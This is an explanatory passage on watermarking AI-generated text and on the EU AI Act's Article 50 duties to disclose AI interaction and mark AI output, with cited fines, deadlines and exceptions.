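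Unlike a tell, such a mark doesn't count against people who write like a model, because a non-native speaker is no more likely than anyone else to choose green words. The mark is weak in short messages and in answers where only one wording is correct. Google uses a related method, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini chatbot, and found no significant loss in users' ratings across about 20 million responses. But a recipient without access to the detector learns nothing from the mark, and people who run an open model themselves can leave it out.

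According to FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, the duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies must tell people that they are interacting with an AI system unless this is obvious, and AI-generated text, images, audio and video must carry machine-readable marks. Systems on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. The law firm Morais Leitão (2026) reports that the European Parliament voted in June to postpone important rules for high-risk AI but left the duties in Article 50 largely unchanged.

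According to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*, tools that only assist with editing don't have to mark their output. People who publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated unless an editor has signed it off. The duty for deepfakes is lighter in satirical, fictional and artistic works. *You Talkin' to Me?*, from the law firm Ropes & Gray, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It adds that companies can sign a code of practice, completed on 10 June 2026, and use it to show that they meet the marking and labelling duties.

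The exception for obvious cases makes style legally relevant. A customer-service chatbot might need no notice if its writing is unmistakably artificial, but might need one if its style is plainer. A developer who removes the signs therefore gives companies that use its model more reason to disclose that it is an AI. The duty to disclose that published text is AI-written also covers some of what a model might post to strangers, but not a private thank-you note, even one a chatbot wrote entirely. The note may contain a watermark, but few people would run a friend's message through a detector, so the recipient will normally find out only if the sender mentions it.
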